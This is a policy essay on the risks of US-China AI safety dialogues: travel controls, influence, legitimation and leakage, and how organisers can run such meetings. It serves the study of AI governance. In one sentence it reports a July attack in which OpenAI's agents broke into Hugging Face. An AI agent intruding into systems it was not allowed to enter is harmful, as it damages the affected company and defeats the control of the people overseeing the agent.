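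In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government had begun to require some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. The Straits Times' version of the report, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, says the authorities chose people by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer alone. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans but had not necessarily needed permission. By September the requirement covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report, carried by The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule applied to every restricted person's family. The industry ministry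 did not respond to Bloomberg on either occasion.

The claim that China restricts travel by AI researchers is probably true. Several news organisations with separate sources described the same policy over eighteen months, and the state has long placed similar restrictions on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. Citing Bloomberg, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says top researchers at more companies must now hand their passports to their employers. But the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times mentions passports only in connection with state companies and Party officials, so the passport claim remains unconfirmed.

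In all these cases the reported worry was losing technology or people to the United States. None of the reports describes a researcher who got into trouble for discussing red lines or signing a scientists' statement. But a person who needs permission to go abroad needs it for a safety workshop as well as for a job interview, and the official who decides may not distinguish between the two. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to the Paris summit of February 2025. He may have had many reasons, including his company's sudden fame that winter.

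The controls probably change who attends exchanges more than they reduce the number of exchanges. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues reported in the *Financial Times* that employees of leading Chinese and American AI companies took part in unofficial talks in the weeks before the September summit. Staff of Concordia AI travelled to the United States in October. A policy scholar could reveal less technical knowledge than an engineer who has trained a large model, so officials have less reason to stop the scholar from travelling. The meetings would then have even fewer of the technical participants Xu and Sun wanted.

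### The companies that stayed away in July 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent a bipartisan delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July 2026, its first visit since 2019. The commission advises Congress, and its annual reports regularly recommend tougher measures against China. Its members met Chinese officials, think tank experts and business representatives, but not some of the technology companies they had asked to see. The vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said the absence of those meetings was "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

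Kuiken did not name the companies in that remark. *美國會鷹派代表團隔7年訪中吃閉門羹 科技巨頭集體拒見*, in the US Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, lists Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, but attributes the list only to what is "understood". The companies' identities are therefore not well established, although the refusal is.

Two analysts attributed the refusal to the commission's role. Ifeng's *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026), a Chinese account of Razdan's article, quotes Denis Simon, a longtime student of Chinese technology. Simon said that China sees the commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral investigator, so frank talks between its members and company executives would carry risk for little strategic gain. David Zhang of Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, said that anything an executive told the delegation might appear in the annual report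 and become a reason for further restrictions. World Journal adds that the commission cannot relax export controls, so a company could expect nothing in return.

These explanations don't require an order from Beijing, though one is possible. Public signals from the Chinese side were mixed. The Chinese embassy in Washington welcomed the trip, according to World Journal's *暌違7年的中國行結束 USCC：致力每年至少一次訪華*, while *The Uninvited Inspectors* (Wang, 2026), a short item on the state-run site China Economic Net, recalled the commission's support for sanctions. Even officials who met the delegation could have told companies to avoid it. The companies could also have decided on their own that officials would not welcome their giving information on Chinese technology to a body that investigates China for Congress.

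Three months earlier, Alibaba and DeepSeek had received the American and British writers who toured Chinese laboratories, so neither company was refusing all Westerners. The writers could only publish articles, whereas the commission could recommend laws. But circumstances had also changed since the writers' visit. Bloomberg had reported the new travel approvals in May, and the delegation arrived as the US government was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. It is therefore unclear whether the companies were wary of the commission in particular or had become more cautious about foreign visitors in general. Kuiken wants the commission to visit at least once a year. If the same companies refuse again when tensions are lower, while still receiving other Americans, the cause is more likely to be the commission itself.

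Companies may have the same worry about safety exchanges as about investigations for Congress. If a Chinese laboratory admits at a workshop that its model helps users with dangerous biology, the admission could help the Americans prevent an attack, but it would also give American politicians an argument for keeping the laboratory's products out of the United States. Some American analysts have already cited the weak refusals of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as a reason for the two governments to talk about safety, and less friendly readers could cite them to call for a ban. A company that had supplied such evidence at a workshop would then have to explain to its own government why.

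### The charge that safety is containment

Chinese experts who warn about AI also face the suspicion that such warnings are an American attempt to hold China back. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes a common view that the Party regards talk of doom as either Western paranoia or "a containment strategy". Its writer finds some evidence for this view but thinks it misses much of what happens in China.

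Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 gave the suspicion new support by openly combining a plea for safety with a plan to keep China behind. He wanted American laboratories to slow down while the United States stayed ahead. Olcott and colleagues report that he proposed restricting China's access to advanced chips and acting against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models.

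Global Times quoted an unnamed Chinese expert who said that Amodei's motives were mainly commercial and that he risked turning safety into a zero-sum contest between countries. Amodei's motives have no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, since a company can profit from describing a danger accurately as well as from exaggerating it.

The essay also disappointed people who wanted to cooperate. Xiao Qian, a vice-dean at Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, told Olcott and colleagues that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States on the most serious risks. She said that Amodei had made the room for cooperation seem smaller than they had expected, and that tying the subject to national security made cooperation even harder. Her department had taken part in the recent unofficial talks with Americans. Her complaint was probably sincere, and it was also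 a safe one for a Chinese scholar to make in a foreign newspaper.

The Ministry of State Security, whose officers might investigate a Chinese scholar's foreign contacts, was also publishing warnings about AI. Olcott and colleagues describe one that September, which covered cyberattacks, data theft, political instability and military conflict, as among the broadest so far from a senior Chinese authority. Trivium China notes that the minister, Chen Yixin, discussed some of the existential risks in an essay and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy. Xi had spoken of loss of control in July, so by autumn a Chinese professor who said that AI might escape human control was repeating a point the country's leader had made.

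Recommending a remedy is riskier. An expert who proposed that Chinese companies slow down, or let foreigners audit them, would be asking for something close to what Amodei wanted and Beijing had refused. A person familiar with the thinking of Chinese regulators told Olcott and colleagues that strict controls would not serve the national interest while China was still catching up. Anyone who argues otherwise in Beijing can expect to be asked whose interests they serve. They are likely to lose invitations, grants and some influence with officials. These losses are hard to document because ministries do not announce when they stop consulting a professor.

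Some outspoken experts have done well, including Andrew Yao, whom Xi has praised publicly. Concordia AI rates 47 leading models on ability and safety and publishes the results in Chinese and English. *Nathan Goes to China*, from the American AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic score higher than the Chinese companies, and that Concordia publishes the ratings "without apparent difficulty". Telling Chinese readers that American models are safer is more awkward than repeating a slogan about cooperation, but milder than asking the companies to stop.

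Much of the Chinese disagreement with Amodei may also be honest. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, thinks Chinese companies and policymakers believe that AI capable of rapidly improving itself is still far away, partly because they have less computing power. People who expect no crisis soon have little reason to accept a pause, whether or not the state pressures them. An investor in two Chinese model companies told Olcott and colleagues that he hardly heard safety mentioned at investors' meetings. Foreign visitors should therefore not assume that every engineer who keeps quiet about AI risk is worried about it but afraid to say so.

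Chinese experts can now call for better controls by citing accidents in American laboratories instead of American essays, which is safer because it would be difficult to accuse them of working for Anthropic. Chan notes that Chinese state media reported widely on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A senior official at the Cyberspace Administration cited such incidents when he warned of "extreme loss of control".

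### Who pays for safety work

A ChinaTalk writer thinks the main obstacle to independent safety work in China is money rather than ideology. The writer met talented people in Beijing who would have liked to do such work full-time, but few posts exist outside poorly funded doctoral programmes, and graduates who worry about AI are expected to find a "real" job. If this is right, the small number of independent Chinese voices is not necessarily proof of fear.

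Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires, so the money exists in principle. But the Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and Article 4 places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States. Donors mostly choose established causes, and health and education took 62% of the Chinese total. Companies gave 77% of that total, whereas individuals gave most of the American money. A Chinese company needs the government's goodwill for its main business, so it has little reason to finance a group that might criticise AI policy.

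Private donors' caution leaves the field largely to the state. ChinaTalk names the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and a national standards committee as the largest institutions doing safety work, and notes that none of them works mainly on safety. The Shanghai laboratory comes closest, with about one in ten papers in Concordia's database of Chinese research on the most serious risks, but it also builds its own models. Its head, Zhou Bowen, leads the standards committee's working group on AI safety, so a researcher there can influence national rules in a way that no small non-profit could. But someone with an unpopular idea must first convince a superior who has other priorities, whereas in the United States they might find a foundation willing to fund it for a few years.

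Western money would make a large difference in such a small field. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety, so one per cent would be $2.5 million to $6 million. The law on foreign organisations makes such funding difficult, because the money has to go through a structure that the Chinese government accepts. The law has already changed where Chinese non-profits get their money. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many went from raising 80–90% of their funds abroad to 80–90% at home in the years after it was adopted.

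Even a lawful grant could be dangerous. The Counter-Espionage Law mentions activities funded by a foreign spy service, which gives an investigator a reason to ask where money ultimately came from. A grant also supports the containment charge. ChinaTalk expects much of the next wave of philanthropy to come from people who grow rich when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A Chinese group that used such money to argue for limits on Chinese AI would be taking money made from the competitors of the companies it wanted to restrain. Even if the group were sincere, it could find it almost impossible to defend itself in a Chinese newspaper.

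Organizations can also survive by selling services, and some Chinese companies now sell safety testing. A business with paying customers does not need foreign donors or ministry funding, which may be part of the appeal of Concordia's social enterprise model. But the likely customers are AI companies and government bodies, and a firm that depends on them for income will hesitate to embarrass them.

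### Protection that looks like control

Official sponsorship solves several of these problems. A state-backed institute can sign the invitation letters, get permission for a conference and pay for it without foreign money. Its researchers can tell a suspicious security officer that the government wanted the meeting. When Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA had government support, she was telling foreigners that it spoke for China. Members of the network who were nervous about talking to foreigners could also read this as permission to do so.

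A sceptic in Washington reads the same sentence as an admission of state control. An independent Chinese group looks better to the sceptic, but it is poorer and more vulnerable, and it may have no one to ask for help if the police investigate it.

The Chinese executives who reportedly had to brief officials after visiting the United States were following a general instruction. An organiser should therefore assume that the Chinese authorities will hear about any meeting, and should not take a guest's reporting as evidence about that guest in particular.

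Sponsorship is also less secure than it looks from abroad. A ministry may approve of a dialogue one year and decide the next that it leaks technology, when the participants' names are already on the joint statement. The regulation that took effect in September 2026 does not list attending a safety conference as an offence, but it also does not guarantee that one office's approval of a trip will satisfy another. Song and Guan write that an employer's approval likewise does not stop a different authority from imposing a lawful exit ban.

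## Safeguards and where they conflict

Foreign organisers decide who pays for a meeting, where it happens, whom to invite and whose names to publish afterwards, though they cannot stop a Chinese ministry from changing its mind about a trip. Think-tank researchers and security officials give advice on these choices, and a few laws also apply. Almost none of this advice covers all four dangers, and different advisers had different ones in mind.

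### The 2023 guide for organisers

The most detailed advice is still the guide that Guest and colleagues published on 31 October 2023. It was written for meetings of mostly technical people, none of them speaking for a government, about AI systems that do not do what their makers intended. Guest and colleagues had few safety dialogues to learn from and, by their own account, limited experience, so they studied the Pugwash conferences, a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California where scientists wrote safety rules for DNA experiments, and a series of workshops on AI ethics. They also used two handbooks by people who run unofficial peace talks.

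The advice to use non-partisan money also rules out foundations known to be hawkish or dovish toward any participating country. People who think a meeting is biased will stay away or ignore its conclusions, and Eaton's money damaged Pugwash's credibility in the United States in this way. At a neutral venue, neither side seems to control the event, so guests may speak more freely. The venue should also be easy to reach, since visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash.

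Participants from third countries can make a meeting look less like a contest between two powers, which protects those who attend and may help them agree. But Guest and colleagues cite a list of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, and apart from China, only India is neither the United States nor a clear US ally. An organiser who invites the best foreign experts may therefore make the Chinese guests feel outnumbered.

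The Chatham House Rule lets people speak freely and stops a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it. Guest and colleagues are less sure about hiding the guest list. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending and stops one controversial guest from discrediting the others, but guests whose names are public may gain credibility that helps them promote safety at home. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers could name only some guests and disclose that the list is partial. A published summary shows each side that the other is worried too and could show funders which research the group thinks is missing, but it will attract less attention without names.

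To prevent leakage, organisers are advised to set clear rules against sharing technical insights that would speed up AI development, and to choose guests who will follow them. They might even leave out people who build the most advanced systems. This is hard to reconcile with the same advice's recommendation to invite mainly technical people and discuss research findings, on the grounds that problems with right answers help rivals trust each other.

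### The harms that the guide covers

The guide's chapter on harmful outcomes covers three. First, talk of catastrophe may persuade people that AI is powerful and make them want it sooner. Guest and colleagues say that they and people they know have seen this reaction repeatedly. Second, taking part may damage participants' influence at home. The third is leakage.

The chapter does not cover legitimation of the Chinese state's goals or united front work. Its closest discussion is a warning about participants' reputations, where Guest and colleagues advise organisers to explain why rivals should cooperate and to invite people with a mix of opinions about the other country. Organisers could use this advice to answer mistaken critics, but it would not help them find out whether the critics were right, for example if a security ministry ran the co-host, as happened with the China Reform Forum.

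Elsewhere in the guide, Guest and colleagues note that Chinese participants will on average have closer ties to their government than Americans do, which may limit what they can say. They don't explain how to check those ties. They also treat career damage as much the same for both nationalities, although a Chinese researcher may lose permission to travel.

One of the guide's three authors, Fynn Heide, is now executive director of the Safe AI Forum, which he co-founded to run IDAIS. The guide's advice can therefore be compared with his later work. He had worked for several firms and institutes that study China, according to *Fynn Heide*, a profile on FAR.AI's website. FAR.AI's chief executive sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

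IDAIS follows the guide in publishing its conclusions and including people from third countries. It has been more open about names than the guide requires. Its participants page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, gives the signatories' posts and institutions and the statements they signed. It has been less strict about neutral ground, since every meeting so far has been in China or a country allied to the United States. Alternating between the two sides may be a reasonable substitute, and a Chinese venue spares the Chinese guests a trip abroad.

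The forum's funding is also a little clearer than its own announcements suggest. *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, a page on the website of the American Packard Foundation, lists grants for IDAIS of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. This fits the guide's advice well, at least from an American point of view. But the foundation filed the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", which a security officer in Beijing might take as evidence of the "political activities" that Chinese law forbids foreign non-profits to carry out.

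### What research-security officials advise

British and Australian officials have written a good deal of advice for researchers who work with foreign institutions, mostly to prevent the loss of valuable research. The British advice is called Trusted Research. *Trusted Research Guidance for Academia*, from the government security agency CPNI, warns that organisations in countries with different values can misuse joint research. *Countries and Conferences* (2024), published after the agency was renamed the National Protective Security Authority, is the part of the advice that comes closest to covering dialogues.

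In a booklet for travellers, the National Protective Security Authority advises them to assess the risks of the trip and take only the data they need, because officials in some countries can legally copy a laptop's contents at customs. It also advises them to declare payments and valuable gifts, throw away free USB sticks, and take legal advice before signing any undertaking connected with a conference. They should politely refuse to answer pressing questions and report anything suspicious when they get home. The Authority asks managers to take special care of staff whose nationality leaves them with fewer rights abroad.

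The booklet also warns about China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which lets the intelligence agencies compel Chinese organisations and individuals to help them. Organisers should keep this in mind, but the law applies equally to every Chinese guest, so it doesn't help in choosing among them.

Little of this is compulsory. The main exception is for people with public research money. *Trusted research and innovation principles and expectations*, from Britain's research funding body UKRI, makes it a condition of grants to check the organisations in a research partnership, collaboration agreement or commercial contract, though a two-day conversation may not count as any of these. British academics with doubts can consult a government advice team whose service opened in March 2022, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). The team serves the academic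 sector, so a small charity that runs dialogues may have to manage without it.

The booklet does not mention legitimation or joint statements. It also has no advice for hosts of a foreign delegation who worry about what will happen to their guests when they return home.

The Australian advice deals with influence more directly. The *Guidelines to Counter Foreign Interference in the Australian University Sector* (2021), written by the University Foreign Interference Taskforce, a joint body of officials and universities, distinguish influence from interference. All governments openly try to influence others, and this can improve public debate. Interference is coercive, covert, deceptive or corrupting, and goes against Australia's interests. By this test, a scholar who defends Beijing's policies is doing nothing wrong unless a foreign government is secretly directing them.

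The taskforce treats openness as the main remedy. It says universities should ask staff in sensitive work whether they receive foreign money, hold posts or honorary titles abroad, or have ties to a foreign government, army, police force or intelligence service. Universities should also check who owns and runs a partner institution, and write agreements that they can end if the partner has given false information. The taskforce adds that finding a risk does not mean the activity has to stop.

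An organiser could use almost all of this advice, but it does not cover legitimation, which happens in the open. If a Chinese newspaper reports truthfully that a famous scientist attended a conference, nobody has deceived or coerced anyone, so the report is not interference under the taskforce's definition. The same applies to united front work that consists of hospitality. The advice also protects Australian staff and students much better than it protects visitors, whose answers to questions about military or intelligence ties could endanger them at home.

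### Registration laws and the Logan Act

Some countries make people declare publicly that they are working for a foreign government. The oldest such law is the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. It requires anyone who tries to influence American policy or public opinion at the order or request of a foreign government, party or organisation to register with the Justice Department and disclose the arrangement. Genuine academic and scientific work is exempt. An American therefore does not need to register to attend a workshop in Beijing, but may have to if they agree to take the host's policy paper to a Senate office.

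Britain's scheme, which began in July 2025, requires people to register within 28 days if a foreign power directs them to carry out political influence in the country. The government initially put Russia and Iran in a stricter tier, but not China. Australia has had a similar scheme since 2018, but another of its laws is more likely to affect a dialogue. The University Foreign Interference Taskforce notes that this law requires public universities to notify the foreign minister before and after they enter certain arrangements with foreign bodies, and lets the minister intervene. It covers arrangements with foreign universities that lack institutional autonomy, which would probably include most Chinese ones.

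These laws cover acting under instructions, which is the clearest form of influence work and the hardest to prove. They do not apply to a guest who avoids embarrassing his hosts only because he has come to like them. It can also be hard to tell whether a request from a professor at a Chinese state university comes from the state. If an American registers, the public file names the Chinese institution, which might not want to appear in an American database of foreign agents.

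The Logan Act of 1799 forbids American citizens to deal with a foreign government without U.S. authorization if they intend to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. Offenders face up to three years in prison. Prosecutors have brought charges only twice, in 1803 and 1852, and have never won a conviction.

The organiser of an AI safety dialogue wants to change what Beijing does, so the Logan Act cannot be dismissed entirely. It requires no registration or permit, and the two governments have no obvious dispute about whether models should help terrorists. But export controls on chips are an American measure that Chinese participants would like to defeat, and an American who helped them plan how to do that would be at greater legal and political risk. Guest and colleagues sensibly advise keeping to AI and reminding everyone that they represent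 only themselves. The Act does not address legitimation or leakage, and it does not protect the Chinese guests.

### An invented dialogue: the counterpart, the money and the place

Suppose a small American non-profit wants to hold a two-day meeting of 20 people on how developers test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Eight participants would come from the United States, eight from China and four from other countries. A policy institute at a Beijing university has offered to co-host.

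The organiser begins by checking the institute against the Australian list of things to look up: owners, managers, board members and legal troubles. The organiser also looks for joint work with military universities, searches the American trade blacklist, and checks the address on the institute's registration, because that kind of record helped Joske to identify the China Reform Forum. These checks reduce the danger that an intelligence service is hidden behind the invitation, and the danger of leakage to a military laboratory.

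Vetting could also endanger the Chinese guests. If the organiser emailed them the Australian questions about military and intelligence ties, a Chinese investigator could treat the answers as national security information passed to foreigners. In March 2023 the Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks, and detained five employees. So the organiser sends the questionnaire only to the Western guests and relies on public records for the Chinese ones, which means it will know less about the people it most wants to check.

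Two American foundations pay for the venue and the Western guests. The organiser refuses money from AI companies because accepting it would strengthen the suspicion in Beijing that safety is a way of containing China. The Beijing institute pays for its own people's flights. This reduces influence, because neither side owes the other for a free trip, and no Chinese guest has to explain an American grant. The drawback is a little more legitimation, because the institute is a paying co-host and can fairly claim some of the credit. The organiser also asks both foundations how they will describe the grants online.

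The meeting takes place in Singapore, at a time when no big government-backed conference is on nearby. Neither government can use its own capital as the backdrop, and the Western guests' laptops do not pass through Chinese customs, so legitimation and leakage both become less likely. But exposure increases because the eight Chinese guests have to travel abroad, whereas they could attend a meeting in Beijing without leaving the country. An engineer from a leading company may not get permission to travel.

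### The guests, the agenda and the rules

The organiser lets the institute propose four of the Chinese guests and chooses the other four itself. If the institute picked all eight, it would probably pick politically safe people, and Mattis regards control of the platform as the mark of united front work. But a foreigner's special request for a particular scholar may draw attention to that person, so the organiser sends all eight invitations through the institute.

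The organiser also invites an American who thinks such meetings are a mistake. Guest and colleagues recommend a range of opinions so that outsiders do not see the group as soft or hostile. A sceptic can also notice flattery or evasion and write about it afterwards. But Chinese guests take a greater risk by sitting down with a known critic of their government, particularly one who might later give evidence to Congress. The organiser therefore chooses an academic with no official role and tells everybody in advance.

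Including the four participants from other countries may make the meeting look more legitimate. Guest and colleagues favour this, because people often see meetings of a few great powers as less legitimate, but it is also what critics of legitimation worry about. If Beijing wants to impress officials in Brazil or Kenya, an adviser from one of those countries who comes home saying that the Chinese were reasonable is more useful to it than an American who says so. The organiser can accept this if the Chinese really were reasonable, and it invites scientists rather than government advisers.

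To set the agenda, the organiser can use a small poll that Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, described on ChinaTalk in September 2026. He asked seven former officials with experience of talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks, to rate twelve topics by their value and by the chance that official talks would make progress on them. The former officials gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software, a better than even chance of progress. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. AI-assisted chemical and biological threats were among the highest-rated topics for value and feasibility combined. The respondents were Kimmel's contacts and referrals and were not a representative sample, but their ratings support the choice of subject, and the gap between the groups is a reason not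 to promise funders a quick effect on policy.

The first morning covers how each country regulates AI. Guest and Williams consider this topic low-risk, and suggest discussing whether one national regulator, as in China, works better than several, as in Britain and the United States. In the afternoon the group discusses five measures from a 2023 survey of 51 experts, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. According to Guest and colleagues, 98% of the respondents agreed with each of the five, but the experts all seem to have come from the West. The Chinese guests' opinions would therefore be new, and they could give them without mentioning an unreleased model. The organiser leaves out chip controls, military uses and the ways companies protect their models from theft.

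Limiting the agenda to uncontroversial, already public material makes leakage unlikely and protects the Chinese guests, who can show the agenda to an investigator. It also increases the danger of legitimation. Kimmel notes that both governments may want talks that lead nowhere, for instance to look like a "responsible power" or to delay binding rules. A pleasant, uncontroversial meeting would suit a government with such aims.

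The group therefore spends the second morning on terminology. Two bilingual scholars prepare a glossary in advance, in which *anquan* has separate entries for preventing catastrophes, protecting data and controlling political content. Guest and colleagues recommend such glossaries and cite one that seems to have helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security. Participants only have to choose the entry they mean, so no Chinese guest has to criticise censorship aloud, although the third entry may make some uncomfortable.

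The Chatham House Rule applies throughout. The organiser also circulates a page of examples of what not to share, such as results from unreleased models and tricks for improving a system's performance. The chair can stop a speaker. Nobody records the sessions, and everyone hears at the start that both governments will probably learn what happened. These rules reduce leakage and participants' exposure to journalists and online critics.

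A non-attribution rule makes influence harder to trace. Suppose that an American guest later recommends to a congressional committee an idea that came from a Chinese official's former deputy. The guest and their colleagues see an advantage in leaving out the source, because people then judge the idea on its merits. A committee member who worries about influence would want to know whose idea it was. The organiser asks guests who take an idea to a government to say that they heard it at the dialogue. This does not break the rule, and it lets an official ask for the agenda.

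### The statement, the publicity and what follows

The group then writes a joint statement. A vague one would be easy to agree on, and the people who ran the 2023 survey suspected that the survey's abstract wording explained some of the consensus. Vague statements are also the most useful to a press office. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the US and Chinese governments promised not to support cyber-theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The promise was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

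The group chooses a single request, that developers say publicly before releasing a powerful model whether they have tested its ability to help with biological weapons, and who did the testing. They would not have to publish the results. The request would burden companies in both countries, and anyone could count a year later how many had complied. A text like this gives either government less undeserved credit than a paragraph on shared values would.

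Signing the statement is voluntary, but a signature is a permanent record and a refusal may be noticeable in a group of 20, so the statement increases exposure whatever the organiser does. To reduce the danger, the organiser sends a draft two weeks early so that the Chinese guests can consult their employers. This also gives the employers time to edit the draft, which increases their influence over the text. The organiser could publish the draft next to the final version to show readers what had changed, but not who asked for it. This is only a partial solution, because authors who expected it would probably write a more cautious draft.

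On the last day the organiser publishes a page in English and Chinese with the funders, the agenda, the participating institutions and the statement. It names all the Western guests and the Chinese guests who have agreed to be named. There are no photographs with officials. Nobody can prevent the Beijing institute from publishing its own account, or a newspaper from crediting the government with the result, as some did in Shanghai in 2025. But a journalist who wants to check will find the organiser's version first. This openness discourages hidden influence and limits legitimation, but makes it easier to identify the Chinese guests. Even if the page named none of them, listing their institutions could identify them, because a university may have only two or three biosecurity scholars.

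Secrecy would also be risky. Paul Berg, who organised the Asilomar conference, believed that inviting journalists had protected its recommendations, because people could not dismiss them as the work of "a secretive meeting of scientists". If a newspaper discovered a hidden dialogue with a Chinese institute, the American participants would find it very hard to explain, and it might be even harder for the Chinese participants.

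Within two weeks, each Western guest writes a short note about any gift, job offer, request for a paper or unusually persistent question. The notes do not name Chinese guests, in case somebody steals or subpoenas them. Guests whom the institute has asked to do something political at home speak to a lawyer about registration. These steps make it easier to detect influence and leakage, although even a note without names may help a reader guess who it is about.

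The organiser replaces about a third of the participants in each round. According to Guest and colleagues, people who meet repeatedly build stronger relationships and already know the rules, while new people spread the contacts more widely. But participants may be afraid to lose strong relationships, which could make them easier to influence. Newcomers have less to lose but are more likely to say something careless.

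Six months later, the organiser counts the developers that have done what the statement asked and searches for officials who have cited the meeting, especially in third countries. It also asks the institute whether the Chinese guests can still travel, and accepts that the answer may be incomplete.

| Step | Choice in the invented dialogue | Dangers it lowers | Dangers it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
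| Counterpart | Check public records; question only Western guests | Influence, leakage | Some exposure, and far more if Chinese guests had to answer in writing |
| Money | Foundations, with each side paying for its own travel | Influence, exposure | Legitimation, slightly |
| Place | Singapore, away from state events | Legitimation, leakage | Exposure |
| Invitations | Shared choice, a sceptic, scientists from third countries | Influence | Exposure, legitimation |
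| Agenda | Published research and rules, with a glossary | Leakage, exposure | Legitimation |
| Information rules | Chatham House Rule and a list of banned subjects | Leakage, exposure | Influence |
| Joint statement | One request that anyone can check, with a draft sent early | Legitimation | Exposure, influence |
| Publicity | Funders, institutions and all Western names | Influence, legitimation | Exposure |
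| Follow-up | Written notes and some new guests each time | Influence | Exposure, leakage |

### Whose names to publish

Exposure is the most common danger in the last column. Most of the safeguards that critics in Washington, London or Canberra want depend on disclosure or distance from the Chinese state, but a Chinese participant may be safer with discretion and an official patron.

Organisers can ease the conflict over names by disclosing different details about Western and Chinese participants. Influence work on a Western expert harms the ministry, newspaper or other audience that thinks the expert's advice is independent. That audience needs to know that the expert went, who paid and which institution hosted, but it rarely needs the name of every Chinese professor at the table. The danger of being named falls almost entirely on those professors. An organiser can therefore publish all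 the Western names and every institution, and let each Chinese guest decide whether to be named.

Some participants may want publicity. A senior scientist whom the leadership has praised can gain from a reputation as China's voice on AI safety, while a doctoral student can only lose from being named. Guest and colleagues' idea of naming some guests allows for both.

Naming Western guests but not Chinese ones raises two problems. Readers may suspect that the unnamed guests include an intelligence officer, and the organiser cannot disprove it without naming them. Protecting only one nationality also publicly implies that China is dangerous for scientists, which may offend the guests the rule is meant to help. The organiser can soften this by offering anonymity to everyone on request and asking Western guests who advise a government or comment on China in the press not to request it.

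Anonymity also protects participants less than it seems to. Leaving a name off a website keeps it from nationalist commentators and foreign reporters, and perhaps from an official in another department years later. But it will not help if the Chinese authorities turn against the dialogue, because they will have the list of participants anyway.

### What a sponsor can and cannot do

Only a Chinese sponsor, such as a ministry's research institute, offers much protection from the authorities. In return, it will probably want a welcoming speech, a photograph and a sentence about China's contribution to global governance.

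An organiser might limit the sponsor to signing the letters and arranging the permissions, with no say over the agenda, the foreign guests or the statement, and publish this division of labour. It could also offer officials a private briefing afterwards instead of a public ceremony. IDAIS scientists did something similar when they presented their red lines to Chinese officials in Beijing in 2024, although the organisers then publicised it. A private briefing gives the sponsor something to report to its superiors without giving the state media a picture to publish. Critics may object to a closed meeting with officials, so the organiser should at least announce that it took place. A ministry may also refuse these terms, because it may have wanted the ceremony.

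American law makes it harder to work with the institutions that have enough standing to protect their researchers, because the US government often distrusts them. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was an almost ideal sponsor, with state money, respected scientists and a real interest in safety. A year later the US government added it to the Entity List.
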